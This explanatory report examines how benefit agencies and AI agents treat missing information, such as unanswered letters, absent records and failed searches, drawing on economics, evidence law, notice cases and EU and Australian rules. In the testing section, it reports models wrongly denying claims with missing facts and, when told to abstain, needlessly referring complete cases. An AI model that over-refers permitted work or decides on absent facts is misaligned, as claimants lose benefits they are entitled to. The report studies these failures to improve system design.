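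The average among the remaining applicants is €6,000. Once the agency assumes this figure, those with €4,000 send their statements too, which raises the average among the rest to €7,000. Those with €6,000 then do the same. Only applicants with €8,000 have nothing to gain from sending a statement, so the agency can treat anyone who is silent as having €8,000.

Slides from Duke University (2025) list the assumptions behind this result. The person must always have the information, the other side must know this, and disclosing it must cost nothing. The information must also be verifiable, so that people can withhold the truth but not lie. In a benefit case, the claimant also has to receive the question and understand the consequences of not answering.

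The result changes quickly if some people have nothing to send. Lecture notes from the Kellogg School of Management give a formula for this situation. In a simple version, let e be the share of people who are eligible and k the chance that an eligible person has proof. If everyone with proof sends it and no ineligible person can produce any, then

P(eligible | silent) = e(1 − k) / (1 − ek)

The table uses the earlier assumption that 95% of claimants are eligible.

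| Eligible people who have proof | Silent people who are eligible |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 16% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 70% | 85% |

If one in ten eligible people has no proof, about two-thirds of the people who stay silent are eligible. A silent person is more likely to be ineligible than eligible only if fewer than one in 19 eligible people lack proof, the same limit as for unanswered letters.

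### How people read silence in an experiment

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument in a laboratory. One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. If unravelling worked perfectly, only players with a 1 would have nothing to gain from reporting, and the other player would treat silence as a 1.

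Players with high numbers reported them, but those with low numbers often kept quiet. This was sensible because many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. The silent players predicted these guesses accurately on average. Guessers remained too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback about the true numbers.

The experiment does not show that agencies should be more suspicious of people who don't reply. The players with a secret number always had the information, knew that somebody was waiting for it, and could disclose it for free, so their silence was unusually informative. The guessers inferred too little from it, but the experiment did not test whether people would do the same when a letter might have gone astray. Michigan's automatic fraud findings are an example of an agency inferring far too much from silence.

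Several of the courts' conditions test the argument's assumptions. Under section 34, the court considers whether the suspect could reasonably have mentioned the fact, which he could do only if he knew it. The worry about old convictions in *Griffin* is an objection to the assumption that disclosure does the speaker no harm.

### Using a missing record as evidence

In American federal courts, a party may also use a missing entry in a company's books to prove that a payment never happened. Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows this if the company regularly kept records of that kind. The other side can keep the evidence out by showing that the source of the information or other circumstances make it untrustworthy.

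Under Rule 803(10), which covers public records, a witness or an official certificate must state that a "diligent search" failed to find the record. To prove that an event never happened, a party must also show that a public office regularly recorded events of that kind. In a criminal case, a prosecutor who wants to rely on a certificate must notify the defendant at least 14 days before trial. The defendant can then object and insist on a witness.

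A federal appeals court applied the diligence requirement in *United States v. Yakobov* (1983). To prove that a man had no licence to deal in firearms, the government produced a certificate stating that officials had found none. They had searched under misspelled versions of his name, so the court held that the certificate did not satisfy the rule. An AI agent makes the same mistake when it searches a register with a term the register does not use.

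The requirements of regular record-keeping and a diligent search correspond to the two main parts of the detection probability. HMRC's early travel data would have failed the record-keeping requirement for families who came home by ferry.

The rules govern only whether a court may hear the evidence, and they set no minimum for how complete the records must be. A register that omits one job in five might still qualify as regularly kept, so the judge or jury has to decide how much weight to give a missing entry.

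### Default judgments

In US federal courts, a defendant normally has 21 days to answer a lawsuit after receiving it. If she does not, the court can treat everything in the complaint as admitted, except the amount of damages, and enter a default judgment against her. Without such a rule, a defendant could block a lawsuit by ignoring it.

The defendant's silence may still have an innocent cause, and the law requires checks for a few such causes. The plaintiff must show that the defendant was properly served, and must state under oath whether the defendant is in military service. If she is, the court must appoint a lawyer for her before it can enter judgment. A court can also set aside a default for good cause.

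These checks depend on honest records of delivery. Some process servers, the people who deliver lawsuits, have sworn that they delivered papers they had thrown away, a practice known as "sewer service". The problem affects many people because defaults are common. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that, in the places with data, more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits ended in default judgments.

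Under federal rules, a court may enter a default judgment against the United States only if the claimant proves the claim with satisfactory evidence. A federal agency that ignores a lawsuit therefore has more protection than many claimants who miss an agency's letter.

### The presumption of death

The presumption of death also draws a legal conclusion from silence, but it requires better evidence first. The traditional English rule applies when nobody has heard from a person for seven years, there are people who would probably have heard from them if they were alive, and somebody has made all appropriate inquiries.

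In *Chard v Chard* (1956), a man had last heard of his first wife in 1917 and remarried in 1933. The judge could find nobody who would have been likely to hear from her during those 16 years, so he did not presume her dead and held that the second marriage was void. The chance of anyone hearing from her if she was alive was close to zero, so a longer silence would not have been stronger evidence of her death.

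Under the Presumption of Death Act 2013, a court in England and Wales must declare a missing person dead if it is satisfied that they have died or that nobody has known them to be alive for at least seven years. It can revoke the declaration if the person turns up. The US Social Security Administration also presumes death after seven years of unexplained absence when it decides claims by surviving relatives. Evidence that the person is alive, or had another reason to disappear, can rebut that presumption.

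The seven-year wait before a missing person is presumed dead is a convention, since the person is hardly more likely to be dead then than a month earlier. A fixed period lets families settle an estate without waiting indefinitely. Ohio also waits years before removing inactive voters from its rolls, but election officials do not have to show that a voter who still lived in the district would probably have voted.

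### The duty to give notice

A default rule is fair only if people know they need to respond. *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950) concerned a New York bank that had combined 113 small trusts into one fund. The bank asked a court to approve its accounts, which would end the beneficiaries' right to complain about how it had managed their money. Their only notice of the case was a newspaper advertisement.

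The US Supreme Court held that notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances" to reach the people affected and let them object. The sender must use a method that someone who actually wanted to inform the absent person might choose. In that case, a bank could rely on an advertisement for people it could not reasonably trace, but it had to write to those whose addresses it knew.

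*Jones v. Flowers* (2006) concerned what happens when the first attempt at notice fails. Gary Jones had paid the mortgage on a house in Little Rock, Arkansas, for 30 years and had moved out after separating from his wife. The mortgage company had been paying the property taxes, which went unpaid after the mortgage ended. The state sent a certified letter to the house, but nobody was there to sign for it, and the post office returned it marked "unclaimed". Two years later, a second letter was also returned, and the state sold the house for about $21,000, roughly a quarter of its market value.

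The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the state should have done more to notify Jones. When a letter about the loss of a house is returned, the state must take further reasonable steps if any are practicable. It could have sent an ordinary letter, which needs no signature, or posted a notice on the front door. Chief Justice John Roberts compared the state to an official who watches the postman drop a stack of letters down a storm drain and does not send new ones. However, the state did not have to search for Jones's new address, and the Constitution does not require that the owner actually receive notice.

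A returned letter is direct evidence that the owner's silence has no bearing on whether he would have paid. The dissenting justices gave this evidence no weight. They thought certified mail was a reasonable choice when an official sent it, and that it was wrong to judge the method by what happened afterwards. They also feared that states would have to keep trying whenever they learned of a problem.

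The ruling protects people less when an ordinary letter lies unopened in an old flat, because the letter does not come back and the agency learns nothing that would oblige it to try again. An agency might even avoid that duty by choosing a delivery method that does not report failures. Agencies have less excuse with online notices, because their software can usually record whether anybody has opened them. Michigan could have checked this before it treated unanswered questionnaires in disused accounts as fraud.

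### How much checking is enough

US courts use *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what other procedures a person is due. George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when an agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled. He disputed this in writing, but the agency stopped the payments without first giving him a hearing.

The US Supreme Court set out a test with three factors: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. It ruled against Eldridge because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, the main evidence consisted of medical reports, and he could have a full hearing later and recover any money owed. Brennan replied that Eldridge had lost his home and furniture after the payments stopped, and that his whole family had been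 sleeping in one bed.

The court had trouble measuring the risk of error. The parties' figures ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those appealed to a hearing. As with Medicare Advantage denials, the rate depended on how one counted the people who never appealed. The court also noted that some reversals reflected new evidence rather than a mistake in the original decision.

The test can favour simple safeguards over hearings. In the earlier example of 10,000 letters, 2,850 of the 3,150 people who did not reply were eligible. Suppose the agency calls everyone who did not reply, at $10 per person, and reaches 40% of them. For $31,500, it would find 1,140 eligible people before stopping their payments, or about $28 for each wrongful stop avoided. Courts do not apply the test as arithmetic, and they often defer to agencies about costs. But an agency that knew these figures would find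 it hard to argue that the calls were too great a burden.

### European laws on automated decisions

Newer laws deal with automation directly, although most contain little about missing data. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

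None of this determines how a program should treat a blank. A claimant may reach a human who looks at the same incomplete file and repeats the refusal. Article 16 is more useful because it lets people have incomplete personal data completed, though they first have to know that something is missing.

A 2025 ruling by the CJEU may help them find out. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. It suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. If an agency did this for each blank in a file, Carla, the applicant with no recorded income, would learn that a figure below €15,000 would have got her the discount.

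Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of significant adverse decisions based on most kinds of "high-risk" system, including AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The person affected can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The answer could reveal that a missing document was decisive, but the article does not require the agency to say so.

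The act's duties for developers and users of high-risk systems come closer to addressing the problem. Article 10 requires training data to be representative and, as far as possible, complete for their purpose. Developers must also identify data gaps that could prevent compliance and work out how to address those gaps. Under Article 26, an agency that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. These provisions could reveal a flaw like the one in Rotterdam's model, which turned blank comment fields into zeros, but they do not require an agency to treat a blank in one person's file as unknown.

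The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to benefit systems. The right in Article 86 may have little effect before then, because it depends on the same high-risk category.

Simple programs may fall outside the act. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that ends a benefit when a form is late would probably not count as AI, nor would one that divides a yearly income by 26, as Robodebt did.

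### Australia's reforms after Robodebt

The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions by government. It said that people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The government accepted the recommendation in principle in November 2023 and began a public consultation a year later. Publishing the rules would help outsiders find a faulty "otherwise" like the one in the electricity discount program. The recommendation does not set a standard for deciding cases when information is missing.

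From 10 December 2026, Australia's privacy law will require the organisations it covers, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. Unlike Article 22, this requirement does not give anyone a right to a human decision. It covers the information a program uses, so an organisation could comply without disclosing what happens when that information is missing.

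Another Australian law deals with missing detail, but in the government's favour. Until December 2020, officials often had payslips that did not match the fortnights for which people claimed benefits. They used "income apportionment", which spread the pay on each slip evenly over the days it covered. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that this had been unlawful, and in 2025 Parliament validated the method retrospectively. The method involves a much smaller guess than Robodebt's because it usually spreads pay over two weeks instead of a year, but it can still put earnings in the wrong fortnight if someone worked all their shifts in the first week of the pay period.

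## How an AI agent should decide when a signal is missing

Most of these laws concern notice, proof and explanation, so an agency still has to decide what its software should do when a particular signal is missing. The table gives a six-step procedure for an AI agent and applies it to the unanswered letter about Carol Denning's job. The last column shows which steps are supported by evidence and which are only reasoned proposals.

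| Step | In Denning's case | Support |
|---|---|---|
| State the fact in question and the signal expected | If the garden centre paid her in weeks three and four, its payroll should show it | Experiments with unemployment cases |
| Check that the source covers the person, period and event | Has the garden centre filed its return for those weeks? | Experiments show that models often get this wrong |
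| Check that the channel worked | Did the letter reach her? Did the search run properly? | Experiments show the problem, but the remedy is a proposal |
| Compare how often eligible and ineligible people leave the same gap | 30% and 60% ignore such letters | Probability theory, but no trial with agents |
| Consult an independent source | Telephone the garden centre | HMRC's experience with payroll records |
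| Decide, ask or refer to a human | Ask what the garden centre paid her | Experiments outside benefits, with mixed results |

### Listing the facts first

Afane and colleagues tested the first step with 250 questions about unemployment law in Colorado. They withheld one to four essential facts from 56% of the questions, so the right answer to those was "inconclusive". Four AI systems that had the state's rules but no special instructions gave that answer only 15% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied the claim in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

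The researchers then divided the work among three agents. One lists the legal requirements without judging the case, a second marks each requirement as satisfied or unaddressed, and a third reviews those judgements. The system decides only if no critical requirement remains unaddressed, and otherwise names the missing fact. It gave the right answer in 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. When the researchers merged the second and third agents, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%, which suggests that the separate review matters. However, the questions were short written scenarios, and real claims also contain vague statements and facts of disputed relevance.

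A missing fact doesn't always affect the decision, as with Elsa, whose income disqualified her wherever she had lived. To find out, the agent can try each value the missing fact might take and see whether the decision changes. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), a test of clinical judgement, reports that language models sometimes declined to judge when the missing item could not change the conclusion, but more often judged too early when it could. Where the eligibility rules are simple, an ordinary program can try the values more reliably than a language model.

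Models are also poor at choosing what to ask. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a simulated operator knew facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan. Others sounded just as important but didn't affect it, such as an early return time for a vehicle that would have been back by then anyway. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. An agency should therefore take its questions from a checklist of legal requirements rather than leave the choice to the model.

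### Checking the source and the channel

Since models often misjudge what a source covers, the agency should attach a completeness statement to each result, such as "complete for this employer to 31 March".

Agents seldom check the channel without prompting. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, when a tool returned partial or garbled data, the agents repeated the request at most once in 91% of runs. Repeating it might not have helped, because the researchers had made those faults recur. A second model, added to supervise the agents, intervened only after an error message, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial results.

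A better check is to search for something the agent knows is there. Before concluding that the garden centre did not pay Denning, the agent could look up a colleague whose payslip for the same week is already on file. If that search also finds nothing, the fault lies in the search or the register. If it succeeds, the register could still be missing Denning, but a general failure is less likely. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) describes probing a system to provoke a revealing response as one of three ways an agent can improve its evidence before it decides, along with acquiring missing evidence and rearranging what it already has. The paper is an argument about design, and the search for a known record is also a proposal.

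### When to stop a payment

Let p be the probability that a claimant is ineligible, given the silence and everything else on file. The agency should stop the payment only if

p × (loss from continuing wrongly) > (1 − p) × (loss from stopping wrongly)

The left side is the expected loss from continuing to pay, and the right side is the expected loss from stopping. Rearranged, the rule says to stop only if p is greater than

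loss from stopping wrongly / (loss from stopping wrongly + loss from continuing wrongly)

The threshold is 50% if a wrong stop and a wrong payment are equally harmful, and 80% if a wrong stop is four times as harmful. In the example of the 10,000 letters, silence raised the chance of ineligibility to 9.5%, so stopping would be right only if a wrong payment did more than nine times as much harm as a wrong stop.

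In HMRC's Child Benefit pilot, 61% of enquiries found the claimant ineligible, and HMRC saw this as support for suspending payments at once. By this rule, 61% is enough only if a wrong suspension does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrong payment. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC expected eligible claimants to face a "small additional administrational burden". If that had been true, suspension would have met this condition, but some families suddenly lost income they relied on.

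The rule limits what an agency does within the law and does not give it new powers. However high p is, the agency must still establish the facts whenever the law requires it, as the 2017 US guidance required in Denning's case.

### When another check is worth its cost

Before it stops or continues a payment, the agent should ask whether more information could change the choice. The value of a check is

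(expected loss from the best action now) − (expected loss from the best action after the check)

The agent should make the check if this value exceeds its cost, including the claimant's time and any harm from delay.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this rule with language models that had to decide when to question a user. The tasks included guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, recommending flights and shopping online. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and cost, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative. The models estimated the probabilities themselves, which may be adequate for a guessing game. A benefits agency should supply measured rates instead, because a model cannot determine on its own how many eligible people in a particular city ignore letters.

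### A payroll check that changes the decision

Rachel Moss, a hypothetical mother of two, receives Child Benefit. Airline data show her flying to Spain but not returning, and she has not answered HMRC's letter. Based on the airline data alone, the chance that she had emigrated was one in two. Her failure to reply raises it to two in three.

For two children, the benefit in 2026-27 is £44.95 a week, so paying it wrongly until a review in 13 weeks would cost about £584. Suppose HMRC values the harm of stopping wrongly at £800, which covers the family's hardship, the time they spend proving where they live and the staff time needed to restore the payments. The threshold is then 58%, and HMRC should stop the payments because the expected loss is £267 if it stops and £389 if it continues.

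Now suppose HMRC can spend £5 to check its payroll records. They show a continuing UK job for 60% of eligible parents in her position and 2% of ineligible ones, perhaps because a British employer has posted them abroad. For 300 families like hers, the results would be as follows.

| Payroll result | Ineligible | Eligible | Chance of ineligibility | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK job continues | 4 | 60 | 6% | Keep paying |
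| No entry | 196 | 40 | 83% | Stop |
| All families | 200 | 100 | 67% | Stop |

If Moss has a UK job, paying becomes better than stopping. Stopping every payment across the 300 families would cause £80,000 in losses. Following the payroll check's results would reduce the total to about £35,800, including £1,500 for the checks. Each check saves an average of about £152, before its £5 cost.

HMRC could then telephone the 236 families without an entry, at £10 each. If the calls cleared 20 of the 40 eligible families, they would cost £2,360 and prevent losses of £16,000. HMRC might reach fewer people. In its pilot, it first invited claimants to telephone interviews, but dropped the idea because few took part. In this example, though, the calls would save more than they cost if they cleared just three families.

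The £800 figure is a judgement about harm, and people will disagree about it. But the payroll result determines the better action for any figure between about £40 and £2,860, so HMRC would not need an exact one.

A check is useless if every possible result leads to the same action. If HMRC had already been 99% sure that Moss had emigrated, a payroll entry would have lowered that probability only to 77%, still above the threshold.

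### Asking and referring

An agent that cannot decide yet may be able to ask for the missing fact, or it may need a person to take over. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested these as separate actions on 200 sets of medical evidence. One model made fewer wrong decisions with all three options than when it could only decide or abstain, but it also made fewer correct ones. Extra information had a clearer effect on how readily the model decided than on its accuracy.

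The agency therefore needs to specify when the agent should ask for information and when it should refer the case. A reasonable rule is that the agent asks when it can name a fact that someone is likely to have, such as the garden centre's pay figure, and refers the case when the open question requires judgement, such as which of two conflicting accounts to believe. The agent must ask or refer before it acts. Under the scoring rules of *AgentAbstain*, an agent that completes a consequential action and then adds a warning has not abstained. An "employment not verified" note would be little help to Denning if the payment had already stopped.

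### "Unknown" as a recorded outcome

The US government already uses such a category in its accounts. The White House budget office requires federal programs to classify payments as proper, improper or unknown (OMB, 2021). Programs use a decision tree to check whether a payment went to the right recipient and followed the legal requirements, and if the answer is "I don't know", they classify it as unknown. Programs with high estimated error rates report unknown payments separately, and may have to report in a later year whether those payments were proper.

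According to *Improper Payments*, an April 2026 report by the federal audit office GAO, agencies reported $14.3 billion in unknown payments for fiscal 2025, or 8% of the $186 billion total for improper payments. Another $8.4 billion went to the right people in the right amounts but broke a legal requirement, for instance because the agency lacked some of the required evidence. The accounts therefore distinguish payments with missing documents from payments to ineligible recipients.

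The precedent is only partial because the categories apply to payments the government has already made and don't determine whether a claimant gets the next one. The law also counts unknown payments in the improper total, so an agency that wants a lower total has a reason to demand more documents, even from people who are clearly eligible.

In a benefits system, each kind of gap needs its own code, because each calls for a different response.

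| Recorded outcome | Payment | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Source does not cover the period | Continue | Request the record |
| Search failed | Continue | Repair the search and repeat it |
| Notice undelivered | Continue | Try another address or a telephone call |
| No reply to a delivered notice | Suspend if the law and the loss rule allow it | Reopen the case when the person replies |
| Ineligibility established | End | Give reasons and explain how to appeal |

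A suspension for "no reply" should be easy to reverse. When the person answers, the agency should resume payment from the date it stopped, without requiring a new application. No later program should be able to treat the "no reply" code as a finding of ineligibility.

Paying during an enquiry also has precedents. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reproduces a hearing record about a man whose food assistance San Diego County proposed to end because his income was too high. He asked for a hearing in time, so he kept receiving benefits until the decision, an arrangement called "Aid Paid Pending". The hearing found that the county was right, so ineligible people sometimes receive benefits under this arrangement.

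Notices should name the missing item and say who can supply it. A claimant can act on "we have no payroll record for 3 to 16 May" but not on "we could not verify your eligibility". *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that an applicant who learns of only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, reapply and fail again. It recommends naming every reason, or at least saying that there is more than one. Notices should do the same for missing documents.

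### Testing the system before use

An agency can start by deleting facts from closed cases and testing the agent on them, as proposed earlier for benefit files. Many of these cases should lack only one fact, because single gaps are the hardest to notice. In tests by Afane and colleagues, GPT 5.2 recognised 70% of cases with four missing facts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised only 7% of cases with one.

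The next test is to break the channels by making searches time out, cutting tables short or changing the codes a register accepts. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes failures reported in an error message from those the agent has to infer. The tester must also confirm that each fault took effect. In that study, two kinds of fault occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials. Suppose a fault occurs in 71 of 100 tests and the agent mishandles 40 of those 71. It has coped with 31 of the 71 faults, or 44%, but counting the 29 tests without a fault as successes would raise its success rate to 60%.

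Replaying a case helps to find the cause of an error. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that replays an agent's run with one tool response changed. It injects one fault at a time, but real gaps often occur together. Denning's old address would affect the first letter, the determination and the notice of her right to appeal, so an agency should also test combinations of faults.

If the test includes conversations, simulated claimants should be as unhelpful as real people can be. Tang and colleagues found that after an agent proposed a wrong plan, real people left out the fact needed to correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user.

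The scoring should compare the agent's answer with the known facts. Kaynar and colleagues found that two AI judges agreed on 94% of cases when they made this comparison, but on only 67% when they had to classify how the agent had behaved. System crashes should have their own category so that they don't count as decisions to refer the case.

Good test results justify starting with only a small number of cases. When HMRC resumed its checks in March 2026, staff reviewed the quality of every case and made follow-up calls, and HMRC waited several weeks before doubling the number of new cases to 100 a week.

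### Objections to caution

The agency may pay ineligible people while it checks. HMRC had closed few of its new enquiries by late July, and Marks expects lower savings than HMRC first forecast. But waiting costs little in this case, since an extra month of benefit for two children is about £195, while HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved more than £6,000 for each claimant it found ineligible. Delay costs more where payments are large and hard to recover, so the loss rule lowers the threshold there. OMB likewise tells agencies to consider when further controls would undercut a program's purpose, which implies accepting some errors.

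A second objection is that ineligible people will ignore enquiries if their payments continue when they don't reply. They would if payments continued indefinitely, so the enquiry needs a deadline. After that, the agency can suspend the payment under a default rule, provided the notice arrived, and can recover the money if it later proves that the person was ineligible. Strategic silence would also make a missing reply stronger evidence of ineligibility. If the share of ineligible people who ignore letters rose from 60% to 80%, while the share of eligible people stayed at 30%, the likelihood ratio would rise from 2 to 2.7. The number of people who would behave this way is unknown, and an agency should measure it in a trial.

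Another risk is that an agent will refer every case. When Afane and colleagues told GPT 5.2 to withhold a decision if critical facts were missing, its accuracy on incomplete cases rose from 30% to 90%, but its accuracy on complete ones fell from 85% to 68%. In 1,000 complete claims, that would mean 170 more errors or needless referrals. Their three-agent system avoided most of this loss. An agency should count needless referrals as errors and include staff time in the cost of a referral.

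The hardest objection is that nobody has measured p. Random audits can eventually measure it, and until then the agency can try a range of plausible values. If the threshold is 58%, the agency should keep paying whether p is 10% or 50%. If the range includes the threshold, the agent should seek more evidence or refer the case.

Tang and colleagues use minimax regret, which needs no probabilities. It selects the action with the smallest worst-case loss, measured against the best choice in hindsight. For Moss, that loss is £800 if HMRC stops the payments and £584 if it continues them, so the method selects continuing. But it would give the same answer if HMRC were almost certain that Moss had left, so an agency should use it only when it has no reasonable estimate of p.
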